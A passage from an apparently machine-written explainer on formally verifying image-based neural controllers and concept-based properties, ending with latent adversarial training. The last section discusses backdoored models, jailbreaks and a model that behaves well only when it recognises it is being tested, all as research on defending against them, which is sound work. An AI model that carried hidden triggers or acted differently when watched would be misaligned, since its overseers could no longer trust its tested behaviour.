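The remedy is to unroll the loop, joining several copies of the generator, controller and motion into one long network and rounding only at the end. Unrolling two steps proved 384 cells safe, and unrolling three proved 2,669 safe. Simulations found crashes in another 3,463 cells, and 3,868 remained unresolved. Longer chains required too much computation. In the taxiing system, composition and two-step unrolling together shrank the region in which the aircraft settles from 661 cells to 240, but computing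 time rose from 51 hours with one step to 3,955 with two.

The share of cells proved is a poor measure of how good a controller is. When Cai and colleagues let the braking controller act only 5 times a second, 4.4% more cells contained crashes, but the share of open cells fell from 38.7% to 3.5% because the car moved further between commands, so rounding mattered less.

### Noise values and physical values

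A noise latent has no meaning outside its generator. During training, the generator learns to use random numbers to produce the variation in images that the state does not determine, and nobody chooses which number controls which feature. An engineer who proves a property for all noise values between −0.8 and 0.8 therefore cannot tell whether the proof covers images taken at dusk.

The braking system's generator has four latents that follow a standard normal distribution, but the proofs let each one vary only between −0.01 and 0.01. A random draw puts all four in that range about four times in a billion. Unless the latents have little effect on the generator's output, the proofs cover almost none of the variation it learned.

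In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (September 2026), Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett instead trained a renderer whose latents are physical quantities. Its training data are colour images from the driving simulator CARLA, each paired with the distance to the obstacle and the altitude of the sun. The renderer learns to reproduce each image from these numbers and has no noise input. A latent range from 0° to 90° therefore means the sun may be anywhere between the horizon and directly overhead. An engineer can judge whether that range matches the conditions in which the car will drive.

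The verifier lets the sun's altitude change freely between frames, which are a twentieth of a second apart. This allows changes that the real sun doesn't make, but the proof remains valid because it also covers every drive under a steady sun.

The renderer's design keeps the obstacle in place when the light changes. The state alone determines a set of spatial patterns, and the latent can only rescale and shift their values before the renderer blends them into an image. This restriction may make moving shadows hard to reproduce.

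A proof over a box of physical values covers only the quantities that define the box. The definition of the braking problem includes lighting and weather, but the colour renderer's only latent is sun altitude, and its training images all come from one simulated town. The proof therefore does not cover rain or a dirty lens.

### What the 2026 braking results resolve

Akinwande and colleagues first simulate 5,000 random starts in each cell. If any ends in a confirmed crash, they count the cell as unsafe. For the other cells, they compute bounds on the car's future states forward in time, splitting the problem where the bounds are too loose. If the bounds still don't prove a cell safe, they also work backwards from the collision to show that the states the car can reach partway through cannot lead to a crash in the remaining time. This last method produced most of the proofs.

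| Generator | Analysis | Proved safe | Shown unsafe | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey images, noise latents | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey images, noise latents | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour images, sun altitude | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The new procedure resolved the whole grey-scale benchmark, more than 38% of which had been open, and over 80% of the colour version. These figures include cells shown to be unsafe. The share proved safe is 65% for grey-scale images and 47% for colour. Nearly all the open colour cells are open because the procedure had not yet reached them. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that finishing them would bring the total to about 3,600 GPU-hours, because the last fifth of the grey-scale cells took 880 of the 1,043 hours.

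Most of the cells marked unsafe would be unsafe with any controller. At full braking the car slows by 7.93 metres per second every second, so it needs 57 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. By the same calculation, a crash is unavoidable from about 32% of the starting states, and the procedure marked about 35% of the cells unsafe. Some of the difference arises because the procedure marks a whole cell unsafe if any state in it leads to a crash, even if other states in the cell are safe.

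The complete grey-scale result uses the older generator and its tiny box of noise values. It is an advance in verification because the earlier method failed on the same problem, but it does not widen the range of conditions covered. The colour result has fewer proofs but is more significant, because its box covers every sun altitude from 0° to 90°.

The new renderers are also smaller and more accurate. The colour renderer has about 29,000 parameters. The earlier colour generator had 130 times as many, and its verification problem did not fit in the memory of an H100 graphics processor. On held-out frames, the new renderer's root-mean-square error was 0.118 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.191 for the earlier generator. Its structural similarity, a measure on which 1 means identical images, was 0.82, compared with 0.49. In the taxiing task, where the scene is simpler, the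 best new renderer had an error of 0.032 and a similarity of 0.90. Part of the colour renderer's advantage may come from the test, because it received each frame's true sun altitude while the older generator's noise was fixed at zero.

An error of 0.118, or about 30/255, is still too large for the error allowance described earlier to be a practical repair.

Akinwande and colleagues also had to change the controller. They replaced the colour benchmark's original network for estimating distance, an attention network with 1.73 million parameters, with a convolutional network of 98,000. In a trial of about 10 GPU-hours, they proved 120 cells safe with the small network and only 10 with the large one. The small network is less accurate, however, with an average error of 38 centimetres on held-out frames, compared with 17 for the large one. Akinwande and colleagues also do not claim that the proofs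 are safe from rounding errors in the bounding software.

### Checking perception and steering without the loop

A simpler approach leaves out the motion and checks one decision at a time. In *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020) verified a network that estimates a car's distance from a lane marking. Their generator renders a 16 by 16 image from the true distance d and the car's angle to the marking. The specification requires the network's estimate to be within 25 centimetres of d.

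The verifier checked 400 cells, each covering a range of distances and angles. In 208 hours, it proved the property for 55% of them, found counterexamples in 14% and reached no answer for the rest. Each counterexample is a specific distance and angle, so an engineer can place a car there and see whether the network really fails, without interpreting a strange image.

In another experiment, Serrano and colleagues added a noise latent for gaps in a worn line. They had to limit the capacity of the encoder that learned this latent, because otherwise changing the latent could also change the distance or angle shown. With a different network and a looser tolerance of 50 centimetres, they verified 37% of the cells. The generator and the distance network learned from the same labelled images, so a consistent labelling error could go unnoticed.

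Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, used an autoencoder to find the latent variables. They compressed each road image from CARLA into a code of eight numbers, grouped the codes by steering action, such as left turns, and drew a convex region around each group. The verification task was to prove that the controller steers left on every image decoded from the "left" region.

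Each proof took less than a second. On clean images, both controllers tested satisfied all five specifications. Some proofs failed when the autoencoder was also trained on images with altered brightness. For example, a ResNet-18 controller satisfied all five specifications when brightness varied by up to 40%, but only three when it varied by up to 50%.

What these proofs show depends on how the images are grouped. When Parameshwaran and Wang define the regions, they group images by the controller's own output. If a controller steered left at every right-hand bend, those images would join the "left" group and the specification could still hold. The proof would then show only that the controller behaves consistently across images it treats alike. Elsewhere they describe the labels as the actions of the simulator's autopilot, which would make the check more meaningful because the controller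 would have to agree with an independent driver. Either way, the regions exclude codes more than two standard deviations from the group's average, so the proofs don't cover the most unusual images.

The proof applies to the original images under the explicit assumption that the controller steers almost the same way on an image and on its reconstruction. Parameshwaran and Wang aim for a difference of about 1%. Engineers can measure the difference for any recorded image, but the proof does not guarantee that it stays small for new ones. The proof also does not show that the car stays in its lane, because that depends on how successive steering errors add up.

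### Do surrogate results carry over to real images?

In a small comparison, Katz and colleagues simulated the aircraft from nine starting positions, using X-Plane's images in one set of runs and generated images in another. The paths were similar, and the aircraft stayed on the runway every time.

Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, ran a much larger test on three standard control tasks, including CartPole, in which a moving cart must keep a pole upright. Their generator has no latents and renders one image for each state. They trained it partly to make the controller act as it would on the original image, so it may need retraining whenever the controller changes. After verifying thousands of cells, they ran the controller from 100 starting states in each one, using the simulator's images. No run failed in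 any cell that the verifier had proved successful.

They then used conformal prediction, a statistical method, to allow for the difference between the two loops. Suppose engineers record 99 runs with the original camera, repeat each one with the generator from the same starting state, and note the largest gap between the two paths in each pair. If a new start comes from the same distribution, its gap is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so there is at least a 95% chance that it is no larger than the 95th smallest recorded gap. Widening the proved set of final states by that amount extends the guarantee to the original loop, with at least the same 95% probability.

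The allowance reduced the share of successful cells that the verifier could prove, by amounts that varied greatly between tasks. The share fell from 96% to 94% in MountainCar, from 93% to 65% in Pendulum, and from 85% to 13% in CartPole. In CartPole, the allowance was 0.093, or about 5.3° when applied to the pole's angle in radians, while the specification permits a tilt of only 12°.

The 95% guarantee also applies to a start drawn at random from the whole initial set, not to each cell. CartPole has 3,600 cells, so if starts are spread evenly, the guarantee can hold even if errors exceed the allowance throughout 180 of them. A revised version of the paper, *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, limits its certificates to the surrogate loop and leaves the transfer to future work.

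All these comparisons test a generator against a simulator. The "real" images used by Geng and colleagues were drawn by the OpenAI Gym software. They warn that their generator may struggle with cluttered backgrounds or large changes in lighting. None of the studies tested its proofs on a physical vehicle. Akinwande and colleagues cite evidence that failures found in learned world models also occur in real systems, but this mainly supports using surrogates to look for failures rather than to prove there are none.

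The proofs therefore show that a controller would be safe if its camera produced the generator's images and the vehicle moved exactly as the equations specify. The braking model assumes a fixed deceleration for each command and allows no disturbance, so the proof would not apply on an icy road even if every image were perfect.

Geng and colleagues' statistical method could in principle be used with a real car, and the recorded runs would then reflect its brakes as well as its camera. A finite 95% bound needs at least 19 runs and a finite 99.9% bound at least 999, all from randomly chosen starting states. From some of those states, the car would barely be able to stop.

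## Properties stated in human concepts

A generator lets engineers choose what an image shows and then check how a network responds. The opposite approach takes any image and lets a second trained network decide whether it shows a given concept. If f is the network under study and g the concept detector, the specification is

for all x in X, if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) lies in Y.

For a driving network, g might detect stop signs, and Y might contain only the command to brake. This avoids having to define a stop sign in pixels, but the proof then covers the images that g accepts, which may differ from the images that contain stop signs.

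If g accepts some images without a sign, the property becomes harder to prove, because f must brake for those too. If g misses real signs, the proof leaves them out, and a detector that always output "no" would make every such property true. When the proof covers all images, f can fail only on signs that g misses. If g misses 2% of real stop signs, f brakes for at least 98% of them. Engineers can measure g's miss rate once on labelled photographs and use it for every network they check against g.

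### A detector attached to the network under study

Cheng and colleagues (2019) applied this idea in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* to a network from the carmaker Audi that computes the next point a car should steer towards from a camera image. One property was that the network's output never steers the car far to the left when the road bends to the right. People labelled images by whether the road bends, and a small network, called a characterizer, learned to detect the bend from the activations of one of the last layers of Audi's network. The characterizer and the rest of Audi's network take the same activations as input, so the verifier only has to analyse what comes after that layer.

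The verifier also needs a set of activations to check. When Cheng and colleagues allowed every possible image, they always got counterexamples that experts rejected, such as images without texture. So they recorded the lowest and highest value of each neuron over the training images and checked the resulting box. This box was often too loose because it does not capture how neurons vary together, so they sometimes also recorded the range of the difference between neighbouring neurons. In operation, a monitor raises a warning whenever an activation falls outside the recorded set.

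Cheng and colleagues used images from one stretch of a German motorway to prove the property about steering far left, provided that activations stay within the recorded set. They could not prove that the network never suggests steering straight ahead when the road bends right, and they suspect that the main reason is the network itself.

For some concepts, such as vehicles in the neighbouring lanes, the characterizer did hardly better than a coin flip. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a network's earlier layers discard information that its output doesn't need. If so, the characterizer's failure would indicate that the network cannot adjust its steering to neighbouring vehicles, because its last layers contain no trace of them.

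The monitor detects unusual activations but not the characterizer's mistakes. Cheng and colleagues therefore weaken the guarantee to a statistical one, which allows for inputs that have the property but that the characterizer misses. If 5% of frames show a right bend and the characterizer misses 2% of those, the proof leaves out only 0.1% of all frames, even though it leaves out one in 50 of the frames that show a right bend.

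### Separate networks as predicates

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, use a separate detector, called a specification network, that reads the image itself. Their language, NESAL, lets an engineer combine several such networks with ordinary logic. The stop-sign rule above is one of their examples. Because the detectors are also neural networks, an existing verifier can analyse them together with the network under study. A prototype built on the verifier Marabou proved various properties of networks trained on German traffic signs and handwritten digits, and gave informative counterexamples when a proof failed.

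Xie and colleagues recommend training the specification network g on different data from the network under study, f, and preferably with a different architecture. If neither network was trained on snow-covered signs, both may miss them. The property then holds even though the car does not brake, and a test set without snow would not reveal the problem. In the extreme case, g is a copy of a detector inside f, and the property holds by construction. Xie and colleagues suggest that regulators or inspection bodies, such as Germany's TÜV, could supply reference networks.

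Training f and g separately also makes proofs harder. The verifier searches all possible images for one that g accepts and f ignores, and the two networks will probably disagree about some pattern of noise. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that counterexamples often lie far from any real data. A specification network could also help with this problem by learning to recognise which images belong to the data distribution, but the guarantee would not cover any real image that this network wrongly rejected.

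### Wheels, ears and an image-text model

Training a detector for every concept takes many labelled images. In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) avoid this by using CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text. Both produce vectors in the same embedding space, and training makes the vectors for an image and its caption point in similar directions. Similarity is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Mangal and colleagues measure how strongly an image shows the concept "metallic" by the cosine between the image's embedding and the average embedding of many captions, such as "a photo of a metallic object".

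Their specification language, Con_spec, compares the strengths of two concepts. One example is

if the model predicts "truck", then wheels > ears,

which means that wheels must be more strongly present than ears. A comparison avoids having to choose a threshold above which a concept counts as present. Mangal and colleagues regard such rules as a check that the model predicts "truck" for the right reasons.

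They tested a ResNet18 classifier on RIVAL10, a set of photographs in ten classes with labels for 18 attributes. Because CLIP's concepts do not apply directly to the classifier's embeddings, they learned a linear map (plus a constant) from those embeddings to CLIP's. On test images, the map accounted for 79% of the variance in CLIP's embeddings.

The classifier's last layer and the map are both linear. When the rule compares two cosines, the length of the image embedding appears on both sides and cancels. The search for a counterexample is therefore a linear program over 512 numbers, which takes seconds to solve however large the encoders are.

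Mangal and colleagues derived 522 comparisons from the attribute labels. Trucks, for instance, have six relevant attributes and twelve irrelevant ones, which gives 72 pairs. Most comparisons held on a large share of test images, although those involving text on trucks held on fewer. The proofs covered only comparisons that held on more than 95% of the training images.

Even these comparisons mostly failed. When CLIP itself was the classifier, Mangal and colleagues checked boxes around the average embedding of a class, extending 0.25, 1 or 2 standard deviations in each dimension. Every specification had a counterexample in every box. For ResNet18, they also tried smaller boxes around groups of images that activate similar neurons. Three of these boxes satisfied every specification, but each contained a single input, so the proofs were equivalent to testing that input.

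The shape of a box in 512 dimensions probably explains much of this. Suppose the dimensions vary independently and contribute equally to the difference between two concept scores. If each contribution has a standard deviation of one unit, the difference has a standard deviation of √512, or about 23 units. A corner of the smallest box moves all 512 dimensions by a quarter of a unit in the harmful direction, which adds up to 128 units, or 5.7 standard deviations. The box thus contains points more extreme than almost any real image, which can make a proof fail, yet it would contain almost no real images, like the small latent boxes described earlier for diffusion models. These numbers are only a rough guide because real dimensions are correlated.

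A successful proof would also depend on what the map preserves. In one of Mangal and colleagues' examples, ResNet18 mistakes a plane for a ship. CLIP recognises the plane from the photograph, but when it is given ResNet18's mapped embedding, it also classifies the image as a ship. The concept scores therefore reflect what ResNet18 encoded, which may differ from what the photograph shows. A rule meant to confirm that the model predicts "ship" for the right reasons could hold for this picture of a plane.

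CLIP itself can also misinterpret a concept. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports that CLIP largely ignores how words combine when it matches images with text. For example, it may barely distinguish "a red truck beside a blue car" from "a blue truck beside a red car". This problem affects single concepts such as "wheels" less than the combined concepts that Mangal and colleagues hope to add.

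### Rotating an image embedding towards a prompt

*Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problems of boxes by checking a single curve. It verifies CLIP used as a classifier. Each class c has a text embedding u_c, and the model assigns an image with embedding z to the class with the highest dot product z·u_c. All embeddings have length 1, so the dot product equals the cosine similarity.

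Two prompts define the change. To make a gyoza (a kind of dumpling) more triangular, the prompts are "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza". The method has four steps.

1. The embeddings of the two prompts span a plane. Let e1 be the first prompt's embedding, and e2 the unit vector in the plane that is perpendicular to e1 and on the second prompt's side.
2. Split the image embedding z into a part in the plane, with length r, and a remainder z⊥ perpendicular to it.
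3. Rotate the part in the plane to an angle φ and keep the remainder fixed, which gives z(φ) = r(cos φ · e1 + sin φ · e2) + z⊥.
4. Take the dot product of z(φ) with u_c − u_c′ to get the margin between classes c and c′.

The margin is

m(φ) = A cos φ + B sin φ + C,

where A = r e1·(u_c − u_c′), B = r e2·(u_c − u_c′) and C = z⊥·(u_c − u_c′).

The label can change only at angles where the margin between two classes is zero, and the formula gives these angles directly. Each pair of classes has at most two such angles in a full turn, unless its margin is zero throughout. Solving for every pair and sorting the angles divides the rotation into intervals with a constant label, without any need to tighten bounds. In the gyoza example, the label stays "gyoza" for the first 77% of the rotation and then becomes "samosa".

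If A = 0.2, B = −0.2 and C = 0, the margin is 0.2(cos φ − sin φ). It falls from 0.2 at φ = 0 to zero at φ = 45°, where the class flips.

The curve may not pass through the embeddings of real triangular gyoza, so Yang and colleagues add a misalignment budget δ. If the true embedding lies within δ of z(φ), the margin differs from m(φ) by at most δ‖u_c − u_c′‖, so the label is certain only where m(φ) exceeds this bound. The error allowance for generators works the same way, but here the distance between the two labels is the rate at which the margin can change.

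In the example, suppose δ = 0.1 and the two labels are a distance of 1 apart. The margin equals 0.283 cos(φ + 45°), which exceeds 0.1 only for angles below about 24°. Above about 66°, the other class certainly has the higher score. Between these angles the result is unknown, so a δ of 0.1 removes almost half of the original 45°.

### Comparing the curve with pictures

To test whether the rotation follows a real change, Yang and colleagues collected sequences of images in which an attribute changes gradually. They fitted an arc to the embeddings of each sequence and computed the share of the arc on which the label stays the same. They defined the discrepancy as the difference between this share and the share along the certified path, averaged over images. They compared their method with ExactLine, which they applied to a straight line between the pixels of the first and last image. Their own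 path can end at the angle of the target prompt or of the last image.

The table gives some of their results, in percentage points. Lower is better.

| Images | Change | ExactLine | Ends at prompt | Ends at image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated flowers | shape | 19.3 | 8.7 | 6.6 |
| Generated pets | texture | 18.1 | 7.4 | 6.7 |
| Generated food | colour | 9.3 | 9.6 | 6.8 |
| Real cars | colour | 32.8 | 11.3 | 6.2 |
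| Real food | shape | 14.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Real actions | viewpoint | 30.1 | 14.1 | 4.0 |
| Real aircraft | viewpoint | 31.9 | 26.8 | 27.4 |
| Real aircraft | background | 13.0 | 14.9 | 11.0 |
| Real objects (Caltech101) | style | 10.5 | 11.9 | 7.8 |

Rotation usually beats ExactLine, whose intermediate images look like two pictures overlaid. The text-only version did worse in three cases, all in the table (food colour, aircraft background and object style). A discrepancy of 26.8 points is also large in absolute terms, because the certificate might report a stable label on 80% of the path when it is stable on only 53% judging by the pictures.

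The zero discrepancies are weaker evidence than they seem. Yang and colleagues point out that a discrepancy can be zero because the label never changes along the reference arc, and such a result is little evidence that the method locates changes correctly. CLIP also helped to order the real images, by ranking them or groups of them by similarity to the prompts, so the reference partly depends on how CLIP scores images as more triangular or more colourful.

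### The distance between images and their captions

Yang and colleagues assume that the embeddings of a matching image and text are never more than δ apart. They tried a range of values for δ rather than measuring it on real data, and sampled random embeddings within each distance. The labels stayed the same wherever the certificate guaranteed they would. This confirms the algebra but does not show which values of δ are realistic.

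If δ is 1 or more, the method cannot certify any image for any prompts. The certificate requires the margin m(φ) to be greater than δ times the label distance ‖u_c − u_c′‖. Since z(φ) has length 1, the margin can never exceed that distance, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

Two unit vectors with cosine s are √(2 − 2s) apart, so their distance is below 1 only if s is above 0.5. At s = 0.3, the distance is about 1.18. In *Mitigate the Gap*, Eslami and de Melo (2024) measured the average cosine between matching images and texts for OpenAI's model and for three models they trained on 12 million image-text pairs. The last column of the table is calculated from these cosines.

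| Model | Average cosine of matching pairs | Corresponding distance |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP (ViT-B-32) | 0.22 | 1.25 |
| CLIP, retrained | 0.38–0.47 | 1.03–1.11 |
| Same encoder for images and text | 0.54–0.62 | 0.87–0.96 |
| AlignCLIP | 0.62–0.67 | 0.81–0.87 |

If δ has to cover the distance between an image and its caption, the certificate is therefore empty for ordinary CLIP. Yang and colleagues used a slightly different version, ViT-B/16, but its average would have to be far higher to change this conclusion. AlignCLIP, which Eslami and de Melo designed to bring the two kinds of embedding closer, falls below the limit. But a margin would still have to exceed 81–87% of the label distance, and the assumption concerns the worst pair, not the average one. AlignCLIP also labels only 33% of ImageNet photographs correctly without further training, slightly more than the 31% for ordinary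 CLIP trained on the same data.

The distance is partly a systematic offset between images and texts, known as the modality gap. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang and colleagues (2022) found a gap of about 0.35 in CLIP models they trained with embeddings of 64 to 512 dimensions. According to *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024), a linear classifier can perfectly separate image embeddings from text embeddings after training. Shifting all text embeddings by a constant would remove the offset between the image and text averages, but matching pairs would remain apart. *CLIPPO* (2022) reports an average distance above 0.5 between matching pairs even in models whose averages were less than 0.1 apart.

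A more generous reading is possible because the curve starts at the embedding of a real image, not a caption. The proof depends on how far z(φ) lies from the embedding of the same gyoza after it has become triangular, which nobody has measured directly. In Yang and colleagues' illustration, the most similar photographs in the dataset had cosines of 0.91 to 0.92 with the rotated embedding, or distances of 0.40 to 0.42.

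That may still be too far. Suppose an image has a cosine of 0.3 with the right label and 0.2 with a rival, and the two labels have a cosine of 0.8 with each other. The margin is 0.1 and the label distance is 0.63, so the certificate holds only if δ is at most 0.16, which requires a cosine of about 0.99 between the true embedding and the rotated one. In the earlier example with a margin of 0.2 and a label distance of 1, a δ of 0.4 would leave no certified angle.

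The direction of the rotation is also uncertain. *Cross the Gap* (2025) explains that CLIP's training compares images with texts but never texts with each other. If two captions each have a cosine similarity of 0.3 with an image, each lies about 73° from it. That alone would allow the captions to be up to 145° apart, even if they mean the same thing. Training therefore doesn't guarantee that the step from "gyoza" to "triangular gyoza" in text matches the step between the corresponding pictures.

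In practice the structure is better than this worst case. Yang and colleagues found that synonyms and small changes of wording barely move a prompt's embedding. They also ranked photographs along the direction between the average embeddings of two classes, and the share of photographs from the second class rose steadily along it. This supports using similarity to measure the strength of an attribute. But the test used directions computed from images, so it does not show that directions computed from text work equally well.

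The certificate applies to embeddings, not images. It does not cover the image encoder, and z(φ) may not be the embedding of any image. An adversarial change to a few pixels could move the original photograph's embedding far from the curve, where the certificate would not apply. The certificate also helps little with a new photograph, because once the encoder has computed the embedding, finding the label takes only a few dot products, which is easier than checking whether the embedding lies near a certified curve.

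It is mainly useful for diagnosis, because it shows, without needing new pictures, which described changes bring an image close to another class. Yang and colleagues present it as a complement to testing and warn against treating it as a guarantee for safety-critical use.

### Models with concepts built in

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape, and then chooses a label from that list alone. Earlier studies disagreed about whether this design makes a model more robust. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a bottleneck model built on the same network. Their image generators also had a concept layer, so they could either move the latent code continuously or switch a concept on or off before the generator produced the image.

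They certified each kind of change separately with randomized smoothing. For latent codes, they used Gaussian noise and the usual certified radius. For concepts, they flipped each one at random with a fixed probability, and the certificate gives the number of further flips that are guaranteed not to change the majority label.

This is demanding even for one flip. Suppose the noise flips each concept with probability 0.1. If an adversary flips one concept first, that concept ends up in its original state in 10% of draws instead of 90%. Let p be the top class's share of the votes before the attack. In the worst case, it wins every draw in which the concept is in its original state, and these draws shrink from 0.9 to 0.1 of the total. Its remaining share, p − 0.9, comes from draws that become nine times as likely. The top class is therefore guaranteed a share of 0.1 + 9(p − 0.9), which exceeds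 one half only if p is above 94.4%.

The table gives averages for generated images of 200 bird species and for generated RIVAL10 images. The certificates use a noise level of 0.1 in both spaces.

| Images | Model | Certified latent distance | Certified concept flips | Labels changed by one random flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Ordinary | 0.103 | 0.002 | 42.7% |
| Birds | Bottleneck | 0.092 | 0.001 | 45.0% |
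| RIVAL10 | Ordinary | 0.246 | 1.83 | 0% |
| RIVAL10 | Bottleneck | 0.246 | 1.82 | 0% |

For birds, an average of 0.002 means at most about one image in 500 has a certificate for even one flip. For RIVAL10, both models are close to two flips, the maximum that Zhang and colleagues could certify with 1,000 samples per image, so the test hardly distinguishes them.

These averages include only images that the smoothed model labels correctly, which can make them misleading. In a separate test on 400 bird images with ten concepts, raising the flip probability from 0.05 to 0.3 increased the ordinary model's average from 0.01 to 0.22 certified flips, but its accuracy fell from 100% to 12.5%. The number of images with both a correct label and a certificate for one flip rose only from five to seven.

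The bottleneck had no consistent effect on robustness. When Zhang and colleagues attacked the latent codes of bird images, the bottleneck model kept the right label on 23.5% of them and the ordinary model on 8%. When they attacked the concepts instead, the ordinary model did slightly better, with 44% against 41%. After they added ten classes similar to those in RIVAL10, the bottleneck model had more certified flips on average than the ordinary model, 0.91 against 0.83, but with ten dissimilar classes it had fewer, 0.90 against 0.96.

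All these results concern generated images on which the two models originally agreed, and Zhang and colleagues caution that real images may give different results. The separate certificates also do not cover combined changes, such as a bird's pose and wing colour changing together.

For birds, it is unclear whether the label should stay the same after a flip. Related species may differ in a single visible trait, so switching that trait can turn a correct picture of one species into a correct picture of another. Some of the 42.7% of labels that changed may therefore be correct. A better specification would list, for each species, the flips that should not change the label, and writing that list would require an expert on birds.

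## Training a model to withstand perturbed activations

In the checks on human concepts, nearly every box of activations contained a point where the network broke the rule. Developers can change the network instead of shrinking the box until a proof succeeds. Latent adversarial training (LAT) searches for small changes to a model's activations that make it behave badly, then trains the model to behave well despite them.

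LAT works on language models with billions of parameters, which are far too large for current verifiers. But it is a training method and doesn't prove that the model is robust, because its search can miss perturbations that make the model fail.

### Origins in worst-case guarantees

Ordinary adversarial training searches for inputs that make a model fail and trains the model on them. It can fix only the failures that the search finds, and some inputs are very hard to construct. Suppose a model misbehaves only when its prompt contains the prime factors of a specific very large number. Developers who cannot factor the number cannot write that prompt, so they never see the failure.

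In his 2019 post *Worst-case guarantees*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way around this problem. Developers would train an adversary to look for situations in which a powerful model behaves unacceptably. Instead of producing an actual input, the adversary could supply a "pseudo-input", a description of a class of inputs such as "prompts that contain the factors". The developers would then penalise the model for the bad behaviour it would show on such inputs.

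Evan Hubinger developed the proposal later that year in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. One of his concerns was a model that works out what its training rewards and behaves well only to avoid being changed by training. Such a model could pass any test it recognises as one.

A perturbed activation can serve as a pseudo-input. In the example, developers who cannot write the factors may still be able to push the activations towards the state the factors would cause. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) credit these posts as inspiration for *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. The technique is slightly older. By 2018, researchers were already perturbing the hidden layers of image classifiers, mainly to resist pixel noise with little computation and without losing much accuracy on ordinary images.

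For language models, another reason to work with activations is that they are easier to search than text. A gradient shows how a small change in each number would affect the output, but tokens cannot change by small amounts, so searching for harmful text is slow. Activations are vectors, which a gradient search can adjust directly.

### One training step

Split the model into an early part f, which turns a text x into activations, and a late part g, which turns activations into an output. Let y be the desired output and L a loss, a number that is low when the model is likely to produce y. LAT looks for weights θ that solve

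min over θ of the sum over examples of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ],

where δ is the perturbation and ε its greatest allowed length. The inner problem finds the most harmful perturbation for each example, and the outer problem adjusts the weights to withstand it. Ordinary adversarial training uses g(f(x + δ)) instead, which perturbs the input.

This version is called untargeted because the search is only for perturbations that prevent the desired output. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) introduced a targeted version for language models, in which the search is for perturbations that produce a particular bad output. One step of training a model to refuse harmful requests goes roughly as follows.

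1. Take a harmful request, a refusal and an answer that complies. Run f on the request to get its activations.
2. Compute how a change in δ would make the compliant answer more likely and the refusal less likely. Move δ a little in that direction, and shorten it to length ε if it has grown longer. Repeat this several times.
3. Keep δ in place and adjust the weights so that the refusal becomes more likely and the compliant answer less likely.
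4. Train on harmless requests without any perturbation, so that the model stays useful.

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical setting, in which a perturbation of length at most 6 is applied at the embeddings and at layers 8, 16 and 24. Each round has 16 gradient steps on δ, followed by 4 weight updates. Sheshadri and colleagues found that perturbing several layers usually worked better than perturbing one, and chose four evenly spaced layers with a separate length limit for each.

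Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the size of a perturbation is difficult to interpret or to choose in a principled way. In Llama 2 7B, one of the models they trained, the activation for each token consists of 4,096 numbers, and a perturbation of length 6 can change all of them by about 0.09 or a single one by 6. Developers therefore try several sizes and keep the one that works best.

As a linear example of what the training does, suppose an activation consists of two numbers a and b, and the model refuses a request when the score 3a + 4b is positive. At (1, 1) the score is 7. The most harmful perturbation points in the direction opposite to (3, 4), and each unit of length lowers the score by √(3² + 4²) = 5. A perturbation of length 1 leaves a score of 2, but one of length 2 lowers it to −3 and the model complies. Training can prevent this by raising the score at (1, 1) or by making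 the score less sensitive to perturbations. Here the formula gives the exact worst case, so it would also serve as a proof for every perturbation up to the allowed length. When g consists of dozens of nonlinear layers, no such formula exists and LAT has to rely on the search.

### First results

Casper and colleagues tested whether untargeted LAT protects against failures that developers did not foresee. They first planted trojans in three kinds of model. A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. They then trained the models further on clean data while perturbing the inputs, a hidden layer, or a hidden layer in random directions. For text, they treated the token embeddings as the inputs.

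The gains were largest for images. The researchers trained many versions of a ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet photographs and plotted accuracy on ordinary images against resistance to 18 kinds of attack absent from training. LAT produced all the best trade-offs. Its improvement, measured by the area under the curve of best trade-offs, was 68% greater than that of ordinary adversarial training. Its improvement was also 68% greater for removing trojans triggered by a small patch, but only 1.5% greater for trojans triggered by natural features of a picture. Ordinary adversarial training often made the classifier more vulnerable to the unseen attacks than it was before.

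For a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, LAT's advantage was about 1%. In the chat model Llama 2 7B, LAT removed trojans better than embedding perturbations with one dataset and worse with another, although the trojans were the same. In some configurations, every kind of perturbation, including LAT's, made a trojan more entrenched.

These comparisons also make LAT look somewhat better than it would in practice, because Casper and colleagues chose which layer to perturb by trying several and looking for good accuracy and robustness. A developer who does not know which failure to expect cannot measure robustness to it and so cannot choose the layer this way.

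Sheshadri and colleagues tried the targeted version on three problems, the first of which was jailbreaks. The table shows how often several kinds of attack succeeded against Llama 3 8B, according to an automatic grader.

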